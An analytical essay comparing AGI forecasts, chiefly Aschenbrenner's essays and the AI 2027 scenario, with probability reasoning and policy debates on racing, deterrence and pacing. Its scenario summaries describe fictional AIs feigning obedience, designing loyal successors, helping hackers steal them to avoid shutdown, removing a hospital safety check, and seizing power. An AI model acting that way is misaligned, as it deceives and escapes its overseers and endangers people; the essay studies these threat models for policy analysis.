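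In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reached a far lower number, but for a different question. They asked whether AI would be able to do nearly any human task, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less. They put the chance of suitable algorithms at 60%, of fast enough training at 40%, of low enough running costs at 16%, and of enough chips and power at 46%. With a further step for robots, the chance of meeting all the technical conditions came to about 1%. They also estimated a 62% chance that something such as war or regulation would derail the work, lowering the total to 0.4%.

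One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, called the estimate "unnecessarily conjunctive". The critic gave the example of adding five random quantities. The sum has a one in two chance of being above average, because a high value can make up for a low one. Requiring all five to be above average would lower the chance to 1/2⁵, or about 3%. In the same way, unusually efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips.

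Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, as the chain rule requires. When another commenter objected that cheap AI and a huge expansion of chip production are correlated, they agreed and said that their 46% already reflected this. They would have given the expansion a much lower chance if they had not assumed that the earlier steps succeeded. They also defended their doubts about training, arguing that a program can play millions of games of Go against itself, but a self-driving car has to learn partly on real roads, where mistakes can have serious consequences.

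In their reply, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer the objection that they ignored correlation, but not the one that their steps are too strict. Even if a step's conditional probability is right, the outcome may not require that step. The two sides also disagree about who is overconfident. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought their critic was, and saw their 0.4% as the natural result of being uncertain about every step. But being moderately unsure of each of ten separate requirements means being almost sure the outcome won't happen, so they need to justify the list of requirements as much as the numbers.

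The number of steps explains most of the gap between the two estimates. The geometric mean is 61% for Carlsmith's six probabilities and about 58% for the ten in the later paper. Six steps at 58% each would give nearly 4%, close to Carlsmith's estimate.

### Applying this to the essays

The gains from computing power, algorithms and unhobbling add together, as in the critic's sum. Aschenbrenner's forecast requires enough total progress by 2027, so a larger gain than he estimates from one source can make up for a smaller gain from another. As an illustration, if his errors on computing power and algorithms are independent, and an error of any size is equally likely in either direction, both gains will exceed his estimates 25% of the time, but their total will exceed the combined estimate 50% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities of the first three steps therefore understates the chance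 of an automated researcher.

Three later claims are more likely if progress is fast: that AI can do a researcher's job by 2027, that superintelligence follows within a year, and that a short lead is decisive, because each month of a lead would then matter more. Learning that one of them is true should therefore raise confidence in the others. The training trend and the trillion-dollar cluster both depend instead on investors' willingness to keep paying. The claim that no treaty can hold depends partly on whether a short lead is decisive.

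The forecast of a government project is largely separate, because it depends on American politics. A frightening advance in AI would make officials more willing to act, but it wouldn't determine who controlled Congress, what the courts allowed or whether the labs resisted. China's response similarly depends on decisions in Beijing.

Some events in Aschenbrenner's forecast make others less likely, so it would be a mistake to assume that each success raises the chance of the next. If China matches the United States, America is less likely to have the two-year lead he wants. If American labs become secure enough to protect that lead, China loses one of its main ways of catching up.

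Suppose that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that the three claims about speed each have an 80% chance of being true if it is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. These numbers are illustrative and are not Aschenbrenner's. The chance that all three are true is then 26%, whereas multiplying their average probabilities would give 9%. Suppose also that the government has a 30% chance of taking charge if all three are true and a 10% chance otherwise. There is then an 8% chance that all three are true and the government takes charge. There is also a 7% chance that it takes charge without all three being true, for instance after a serious accident or the financial collapse of a lab, so the total chance of state control is 15%.

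Other outcomes could also happen in more than one way. Superintelligence could arrive gradually in the 2030s without an intelligence explosion, and ordinary commercial demand might eventually pay for a trillion-dollar cluster. A policymaker who cares about one of these outcomes needs to know its total probability, which can be much higher than the probability that it happens the way the essays describe.

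*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls the essays a "series-circuit argument", in which one failed part breaks the whole circuit. The description is too strong for the forecasts, since AGI could arrive without a trillion-dollar cluster or a government project. It fits the case for The Project better, because that case needs fast progress, high military stakes and AI that people can control. None of the ten steps mentions control. Aschenbrenner thinks the problem is solvable but warns that failure "could easily be catastrophic" (p. 5). A race that ends in an American victory must therefore be less likely than the race itself.

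### Why the most likely story can be improbable

Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was often trying to tell "the modal story", according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. He thought a concrete story would be more useful than a list of possibilities. The modal story is the most likely one, but its probability can still be low.

If ten independent yes-or-no questions each have a 70% chance of a yes, the most likely set of answers is ten yeses, with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Any particular set with exactly one no has a probability of only 1.2%. Yet there is a 97% chance that at least one answer will be no. By the same reasoning, a reader can accept Aschenbrenner's story as the best single guess and still expect at least one important part of it to be wrong.

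The probability of the most likely scenario also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the possible futures. "AGI by 2035" includes many scenarios that "AGI in 2027, superintelligence in 2028 and a government project by the end of that year" excludes. The precise dates make the essays much easier to test, but each one makes the full account less likely to be right.

### How the forecasts have scored

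Several people have checked the predictions one at a time. In June 2025, Nathan Delisle checked those about growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and found that Aschenbrenner's estimates mostly held up. One reader doubted some of the evidence on algorithms, because researchers often claim large savings from new training methods that few developers adopt.

The most discussed scoring in 2026 was largely the work of an AI model. For *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude to identify the essays' main claims and compare them with the evidence available in March. Google's Gemini then criticised the results in two rounds. Harris wrote the prompts, chose the framing and revised the presentation, but described the substantive analysis as Claude's. The results covered the abilities of models, competition with China, how well prepared the world was, and AI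 inputs such as spending.

Claude rated revenue the clearest miss, putting the best company's figure at $60 billion a year against the $100 billion Aschenbrenner had suggested for mid-2026. One commenter replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two wasn't so bad, particularly with months still to go. Others disputed the treatment of China. One argued that an arms race was the essays' central claim and that there was no sign of one, since Chinese companies mainly copied other models. Another answered that those companies were more competitive than in 2024, but agreed there was little evidence of an all-out Chinese effort. A third doubted that enough was known to judge the predictions about espionage.

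Harris accepted that the first version had given China too little attention and added a section on it. Fact-checking can't fix this weakness in the method, because the model's choice of claims affects the final score as much as its verdicts do. Harris also posted Claude's answer to one critic, explaining that he had no developed view on those points, so readers could not treat the scoring as an independent expert's judgement.

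A second scoring on the forum, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), rates three predictions as on track: growth in AI abilities, the pace of scaling, and capital spending. It rates one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong. AGI by 2027 and The Project remain open, and two other predictions are too early to grade. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the standards later. In the discussion of Harris's post, the scorecard's creator wondered whether "wrong" was too harsh for the prediction about open models, because some open models may have caught up by learning from closed ones.

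*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds a similar divide. By May 2026, most of the technical and infrastructure forecasts it examined had come true or were on course. For example, Aschenbrenner had expected models to beat the science test GPQA within a generation or two (p. 17), and by then the leading score was above 94%. His political forecasts had a much worse record, but some of them described what he wanted governments to do rather than what he was sure they would do, and several of his deadlines had not yet passed.

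These results should raise the probability of the remaining steps, but by different amounts. In the five-step example, the first two successes raise the chance of fast progress from 50% to 85%, and the chance that the other three steps all happen from 46% to 74%. The technical successes since 2024 similarly support the forecasts of an automated researcher and an intelligence explosion, but less strongly, because spending and test scores can keep rising even if neither happens. They are much weaker evidence that Washington will merge the labs by the end of 2028.

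## The same steps in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) came out in April 2025, ten months after Aschenbrenner's essays, and covers the same decade in more detail. It is a story, told largely month by month, about a fictional American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It includes nearly all of Aschenbrenner's steps, but it has two endings, and in the one where the United States keeps racing, AI wipes out humanity in 2030.

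Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, to write the scenario. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style. Separate forecasts cover computing power, the date of the first superhuman coder, the speed of progress after that, security, and the goals AI systems might develop.

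Eli Lifland and his coauthors chose 2027 because it was roughly their most likely year, although their median dates were later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, even if any particular version was unlikely. They consider their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest. They think the progress they describe for 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster, and at the slow end it would last until the end of 2031.

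### The ten steps side by side

| Step | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training compute | 2 OOMs beyond GPT-4 by the end of 2027, perhaps close to 3 | 2.3 OOMs beyond GPT-4 for Agent-1, OpenBrain's internal model of late 2025 |
| 2. Algorithms | Half an OOM a year | About half of all progress, and 50% faster with AI help by early 2026 |
| 3. Unhobbling | A remote worker that can complete weeks-long projects by 2027 | Unreliable agents in mid-2025, a cheap remote worker in July 2027 |
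| 4. Automated researcher | About 2027 | A superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August |
| 5. Superintelligence | 2028, or 2028/29 on a slower path | December 2027 in the race ending, April 2028 in the slowdown ending |
| 6. Largest cluster | Hundreds of billions of dollars in 2028, over $1 trillion in 2030 | One company's network of sites, worth $200 billion in 2026 |
| 7. Decisive advantage | A lead of one to three years, perhaps only months | Officials fear in August 2027 that six months could be enough |
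| 8. China | Wakes up, builds fast and steals American work | Wakes up in mid-2026, steals a model in February 2027 and is two months behind in August |
| 9. Treaty | None while the race is close | None in 2027, but a deal in July 2028 (slowdown) or 2029 (race) |
| 10. Government | The Project by 2027/28 | A joint Oversight Committee in October 2027, and a merger of the leading companies in November (slowdown only) |

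The scenario is ahead of Aschenbrenner on computing power. By late 2025, OpenBrain is building data centres that could train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP. AI 2027 calls this a thousand times GPT-4's training compute, but its own figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 makes it 500 times, or 2.7 OOMs. Aschenbrenner thought an increase of that size plausible only by the end of 2027. OpenBrain reaches this scale by linking sites across the country, while his table describes a single cluster.

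In a note on September 2027, "AI 2027" gives OpenBrain's project 100 million H100-equivalents, as many as Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster of 2030. Its other numbers imply about 17 million. It puts 5 million H100-equivalents, or 60% of China's total, at a single Chinese site, so China would have about 8.3 million. It also gives China 10% of the world's supply and OpenBrain 20%, so OpenBrain would have twice as many as China.

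### Speed from automated research

Aschenbrenner reaches his date for an automated researcher by counting OOMs. Kokotajlo and his co-authors rely more on METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete. When they wrote, METR had found that this length doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2024 and every four months after that. They assume that the doubling keeps getting faster, so that by March 2027 models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. They also allow for differences between METR's tasks and real engineering.

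The forecast depends heavily on the assumption of faster doubling. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, points out that the forecast agents go from 4-hour tasks to tasks of two years and seven months during 2026. At a steady doubling time of four months, they would reach only 32 hours. The reviewer also expects a superhuman coder, but places its arrival anywhere between 2027 and 2035.

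From the superhuman coder onward, AI 2027 uses a model of how AI speeds up research. Its "AI R&D progress multiplier" compares the pace of algorithmic progress with and without AI help, so a multiplier of 10 means ten weeks' progress in one week. For each milestone, AI 2027 estimates how long people alone would take to reach it from the previous one, then shortens that time according to the multiplier. The scenario allows five months between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher. If the multiplier averaged 10 over that period, the five months would bring about as much algorithmic progress as four years without AI help.

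The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress. AI 2027 attributes about half of ordinary progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so a multiplier of m makes total progress about (m + 1)/2 times as fast. OpenBrain's multiplier is 10 in June 2027, which makes total progress 5.5 times as fast. AI 2027 rounds this to five.

Aschenbrenner also expects automated researchers to make algorithmic progress ten times faster, but OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 50 by September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its Agent-4 model at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million people, while Aschenbrenner imagines 100 million. AI 2027 forecasts faster progress with fewer researchers because each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. The forecast therefore depends heavily on models acquiring research taste, the judgement about which experiments to run.

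Inference Magazine's main objection is that better coders would still have to wait for experiments. In March 2027, OpenBrain spends 6% of its computing power on running 200,000 coding agents and 25% on experiments. The reviewer estimates that this leaves each agent the computing power of 25 H100s for experiments. He would prefer a sixth as many agents and a fifth more chips for experiments. He expects a superhuman coder to make research between 20% and 200% faster, whereas in AI 2027 OpenBrain's algorithmic progress becomes four times as fast.

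AI 2027 already accounts for a severe bottleneck, since an enormous workforce produces only a fourfold gain. Its numbers for 2026 also look reasonable so far. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 early in the year and about 2 by the following January, and Anthropic's August 2026 estimate of a speed-up that is probably less than twofold fits between the two. That estimate is little evidence for or against a multiplier of 50, which requires AI to choose the experiments as well as run them.

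### How the two governments take part

In the scenario, China's leader commits to an all-out AI effort in mid-2026 and starts to nationalize AI research. DeepCent gathers the country's best researchers and moves most new chips to a secure zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. China centralizes because it is short of chips, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power. That share is close to real estimates for 2025 and 2026, but no such mobilization had appeared by late 2026.

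Kokotajlo and his co-authors therefore reject part of Aschenbrenner's case for China as a rival. In their scenario, China never outbuilds the United States, and its share of world computing power falls to 10% by August 2027. It stays in the race mainly through theft. In February 2027 its spies copy Agent-2, the model that OpenBrain uses to speed up its research. They use an insider's access to take about 4% of the model file from each of 25 servers, and finish in under two hours.

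Aschenbrenner fears that such a theft could wipe out the American lead. In AI 2027 it only narrows the lead, because China has too few chips to use the stolen model as well as OpenBrain does. By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and the American competitors are about six months behind, so the theft has made China OpenBrain's closest rival.

The American government moves more slowly than China's. In February 2027 the president's advisers warn him that nationalization would ruin a successful industry, so he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's military contract. In October a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 may be working against the company. The White House then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to jointly manage OpenBrain. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest.

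In *AI 2027*, the Defense Production Act first appears in August 2027 as a contingency plan, and the president uses it only in the slowdown ending, in November. He effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders accept token payments and places in the merged project. *AI 2027* acknowledges in a note that the plan would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if they resisted, so their consent matters at least as much as the law.

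This merger closely resembles The Project, including the labs' supposedly voluntary agreement. But it happens only after the committee has voted to slow down, and its purpose is to let the US do so without losing its lead over China. In the race ending, the government works through one private company and a committee, which might not be enough to confirm Aschenbrenner's forecast.

### When the leading AI can't be trusted

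The two endings diverge in October 2027 over what to do about Agent-4. OpenBrain trained it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and could reward honesty only where someone could check the answers. Agent-4 has learned to look obedient while pursuing its own goals. The evidence against it is worrying but inconclusive, and DeepCent is close behind OpenBrain.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it rather than to OpenBrain. The United States stays ahead of China throughout, and officials come to depend on Agent-5's excellent advice. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace agreement that serves only themselves. Their joint successor kills humanity with biological weapons the following year.

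Aschenbrenner knows that superintelligence could escape human control, but he expects researchers to solve the problem if they have enough time. The value of an American lead depends on this assumption.

| | The AI obeys its developers | The AI pursues its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| The United States leads | The American victory that Aschenbrenner wants | AI takes power |
| China leads | The Chinese victory that he fears | AI takes power |

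Which country leads matters a great deal if the AI systems are obedient, but little if they aren't. With disobedient systems, a lead is useful only because it gives the leader time to stop and fix the problem. But if only the leader slows down, a rival may finish first with an AI that is just as dangerous.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to restrict Agent-4, and OpenBrain shuts it down soon afterwards. Researchers build a weaker model, Safer-1, that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up by December. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety. OpenBrain then uses the extra computing power from the merger to pull ahead again, with models that its researchers have better reason to trust.

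The treaty that follows is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner's pessimism about arms control than it first appears, because he also expects a deal to come after an American lead. When the two countries are level in December, they can't agree on anything. They reach a deal only in July 2028, after the United States has regained the lead. Even then, China's AI secretly betrays its government, and the story ends with a world government under obvious American control.

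Kokotajlo and his co-authors answer Aschenbrenner's claim that a country could easily cheat on a treaty. They argue that AI research depends so heavily on computing power that a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former capacity would do research at only about 5% of the former speed. At that rate, a cheater would need five years to make three months' progress. Inspectors could therefore miss a few small sites without disaster, though the authors accept that better smuggling could give a cheater an advantage in the long run.

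### Critics of the geopolitics

Inference Magazine argues that the arms race in the scenario rests on two doubtful assumptions: that a small lead before research is automated becomes a huge one afterwards, and that a huge lead gives one country a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner makes both assumptions too. In September 2027, with a multiplier of 50, a two-month lead equals about eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress, but it doesn't amount to eight years of new weapons.

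The reviewer also finds the leaders' behaviour "extremely unrealistic". In the race ending, the committee is jubilant at the chance to defeat China, and the president refuses to negotiate while he is winning. The reviewer argues that real governments would be frightened by anything that threatened nuclear deterrence and would want to reassure each other. He has a point about the celebrations, but the story only requires six committee members to misjudge ambiguous evidence under pressure, which is much easier to believe.

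The reviewer also objects that every other country becomes a bystander in the scenario. America's allies learn in October 2027 that OpenBrain has shown them only obsolete models. The reviewer thinks companies would have to sell their best systems to pay for research, so foreign governments would know much more. That would make a secret race harder to sustain and give other countries more chances to interfere.

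### A race with several American companies

A follow-up from early 2026, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, changes the assumption that one American company dominates. It keeps the 2027 dates but gives OpenBrain two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which start the year only a month behind. The follow-up grew out of a research training programme, with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland.

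The competition does some harm. Each company fears losing customers if it waits, and a NeuroMorph model causes four deaths in intensive care after removing a safety check from hospital software. But the competition also gives the government an alternative to OpenBrain. After NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, the president orders Elaris's model and Agent-4 to test each other. The results are ambiguous but count against Agent-4, and he orders it shut down. He then uses the Defense Production Act to move most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

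In the original slowdown ending, the same law gives the leading company more power, but here officials use it to take power from the leader because they trust a competitor more. If there had been a single project from the start, officials could not have chosen between companies.

The follow-up also treats Chinese espionage differently. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal it and forms an alliance with DeepCent's model. China gains the lead, but through a system that its government doesn't control. Better security would still help in this story, but only if OpenBrain hadn't given the untrustworthy Agent-4 a large role in security.

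### Pace and current timelines

AI 2027's authors later graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They then raised the figure to "more like 75%". If either rate held from April 2025, the main dates would move as follows.

| Milestone | Scenario | At 75% of the pace | At 65% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Late 2027 | Early 2028 |
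| Superintelligence (race ending) | December 2027 | Late 2028 | Spring 2029 |

These dates are close to Aschenbrenner's slower schedule. But the calculation assumes a constant ratio, while AI 2027 forecasts that progress will accelerate only once AI does much of the research, so a shortfall in 2025 doesn't show how strong that acceleration will be.

The forecasters themselves also allow for more delay. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario appeared. In July 2025 the team moved its median back by a year and a half but kept 2027 as a serious possibility. The follow-up still called 2027 "a top possibility" in early 2026, but said it wasn't the median.

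### How far the two forecasts are independent

The two forecasts are not fully independent, so their broad agreement does less to confirm either one. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both worked at OpenAI, and both forecasts use Epoch AI's research on algorithmic progress. *AI 2027* also links to Aschenbrenner's essays. Its wider team included Jonas Vollmer, whose venture capital firm had invested early in Anthropic, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

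Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and each forecaster is twice as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Two independent forecasts would raise the chance to 50%, but if the second only repeated the first, the chance would be 33%. The actual agreement falls somewhere between these cases. It is probably closer to the second for the predictions of an arms race with China and a theft of model weights, which both sets of authors had discussed in similar circles.

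Kokotajlo's views don't come only from the essays, though. In August 2021 he published a scenario that correctly predicted chip export controls, $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step. The team also ran about 25 exercises in which participants acted out a possible future, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

Their disagreement about control may be more informative than their agreement about speed. OpenBrain follows a plan published by the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, where Aschenbrenner worked. The plan is to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to muddle through in roughly this way. In AI 2027, the plan fails because the AI that checks its successor isn't fully honest. So people with similar backgrounds can accept the same trends and still disagree about whether the finished system would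 obey anyone.

### A warning that can sound like a call to race

Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, Vance said he worried about dangers like those in the scenario. But when Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

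OpenBrain's leaders give the same reason for continuing to use Agent-4. A reader who takes the Chinese threat from the story but assumes that American AI will be obedient can easily reach Aschenbrenner's conclusion. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic quoted by Inference Magazine, made a broader criticism. She argued that AI 2027 made frightening outcomes more likely by making them seem unavoidable and hiding the points at which people could act.

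AI 2027 states that its aim is accuracy and that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors add that they "emphatically" aren't trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope that nothing of the kind happens. This answers a charge about their motives but not Huang's point about the effect on readers. The second ending partly answers that point, since it shows one vote changing the outcome. Kokotajlo and his co-authors prefer the choice to slow down, but they don't endorse the rest of that ending as a plan and think it makes optimistic assumptions about controlling AI.

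The AI 2027 group published its own advice in July 2026. Axios reports that the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries.

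## Opposite policies from the same trend lines

Aschenbrenner and the AI 2027 team expect similar growth in computing power, and both think superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build it first, while the AI 2027 team wants to delay it until 2040. A compute forecast can't settle this disagreement, because the right policy also depends on how valuable a lead over China is and how much danger rushing adds.

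### A worked choice

Suppose a government can either race or slow down, and it fears two outcomes: people losing control of AI, with a harm of 1, and a rival country dominating the world, with a harm of 0.5. If the government slows down, the chance of rival dominance is 40%, and racing cuts it to 10%. Racing therefore reduces the expected harm from rival dominance by (0.40 − 0.10) × 0.5 = 0.15. Racing is better if it raises the chance of losing control by less than 15 percentage points, and slowing down is better if the increase is larger.

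The table assumes a 10% chance of losing control if the government slows down.

| Policy | Chance of losing control | Chance of rival dominance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10% | 40% | 0.30 |
| Race, if haste adds 10 points | 20% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Race, if haste adds 30 points | 40% | 10% | 0.45 |

Every row uses the same trend line, and doubting it doesn't necessarily change how the policies rank. If there is only a one in five chance that superintelligence arrives this decade, and neither harm can happen without it, the expected harm from each policy falls to a fifth and the order stays the same. The forecast matters more for deciding how much a country should give up for either policy, such as the economic benefits it would lose by slowing down.

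Other inputs can reverse the ranking. The next table shows the most that racing could raise the chance of losing control and still be justified, if it leaves a 10% chance of rival dominance.

| Cost of rival dominance | If slowing leaves a 40% chance of it | If slowing leaves a 20% chance of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 points | 2 points |
| 0.5 | 15 points | 5 points |
| 0.8 | 24 points | 8 points |

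A high risk from racing justifies slowing down only if slowing down reduces that risk enough. Paul Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In lectures in November 2026, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). With the original costs, slowing down would be better only if it brought that 50% below 35%. Someone who thinks a modest delay would barely reduce the risk needs a third option, such as stopping altogether.

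### Lead first, negotiate later

Aschenbrenner's plan to lead, lock down the laboratories and then negotiate with China assumes that a lead provides enough time to solve alignment. If he is right, a lead reduces both dangers in the example.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises an objection to Amodei that applies at least as well to Aschenbrenner. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and every other source of national strength, why assume that the United States will still control it? Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it, and that a country with time to spare is more likely to deal with the danger. But on the public evidence, the American lead is months rather than the two years he wanted, so his plan may not provide that time.

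### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, rejects a bid for monopoly. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think states won't allow a rival to build a system that could dominate them. States can already threaten such a project with cyberattacks and other sabotage, and fear of provoking these attacks could deter every state from attempting one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They would combine it with controls that keep dangerous AI from terrorists and with more domestic chip production.

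They contrast their approach with "aggressive calls to seize strategic monopoly through superintelligence", which is a fair description of Aschenbrenner's plan. They differ from him mainly in how they expect a rival to respond. In the worked example, racing cuts the chance of rival dominance to 10%. If the rival would sabotage the project before it finished, racing would risk war and do little to reduce that chance.

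*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. The paper also questions whether deterrence could stop progress permanently rather than slow it. Aschenbrenner's advice on security would increase the risk of escalation, because measures that keep Chinese spies out of a laboratory would also keep out saboteurs.

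Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that they are describing a situation that may soon exist, and that analysing nuclear deterrence during the Cold War was not the same as advocating nuclear war. They think careful management could prevent both destabilising projects and escalation. That answers the charge that they want attacks, but MAIM's stability still depends on whether each side can tell which projects are dangerous. Nuclear powers can count one another's missiles, but a foreign government would find it much harder to learn that a company's unreleased model had begun to automate research.

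### An agreement to stop

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California write in *The Problem* (2024) that they can't comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. They expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. On that view, it hardly matters who builds it first, and a few months' delay would help very little.

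*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's alternative. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans research that advances towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's safe applications. The ban would also cover research that makes the agreement harder to verify, presumably including methods for training powerful models on a few hidden chips. Inspection is central to the plan because the parties don't trust each other.

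Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, thinks a treaty is a non-starter. He told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the Senate would have to ratify it and that nobody has the technology to confirm that China has stopped. His point about the Senate is weaker, because the United States and the Soviet Union set their 1972 interim limits on offensive nuclear weapons in an agreement that Congress approved by ordinary majorities. Harris still expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI accident with a large death toll, and he wants the means to enforce a deal ready by then.

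Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist yet and hope their draft will guide research and policy. They combine several methods of inspection rather than rely on a single reliable one. This is reasonable for large training runs, which need visible data centres. It is less convincing for a ban on research, because a small team can test an idea on a modest number of chips and inspectors can't see what its members are thinking about.

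### Amodei's change of course

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has changed his position more than most people in this debate. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, he defended controls on chip exports to China and told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that DeepSeek's low costs continued an existing trend. Anthropic later argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid squandering their advantage in computing power. By January 2026 Amodei thought world-transforming AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. He wanted democracies to outpace autocracies while taking care to avoid a catastrophe.

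In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower growth in the abilities of AI models. Amodei's reasons were that AI had started to speed up its own development and that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He also pointed to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

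Amodei still thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults researchers want to fix, and he believes one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

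His plan has three parts: outside evaluators with employee-level access, an agreement among democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still supported his earlier policy on China, including limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation.

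On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for a law: risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a broader limit on the pace of frontier development. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to build its successors. Safety work would be exempt. For the broader limit, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. A developer that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety could not train or release the model. He does not propose values for the thresholds.

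Anthropic has adopted a weaker version on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposes for everyone, though he said it could get longer. The company also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

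#### Objections from both sides

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with Trump, who responded to the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it can hold China back in other ways, such as limiting Chinese companies' remote access to data centres.

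Those controls make his third step harder. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development". A Chinese official who believed that would see little reason to help enforce a slowdown.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacks the plan from the other direction, complaining that Amodei asserts that developers can build AI safely but never explains why he thinks so. Amodei promises to stop if he concludes otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no reason to be confident that Amodei would notice in time. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain their models, so it makes no sense to treat disaster as a fixed probability. Care reduces the risk of many technologies, but that doesn't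 show that developers can make the risk from AI small enough.

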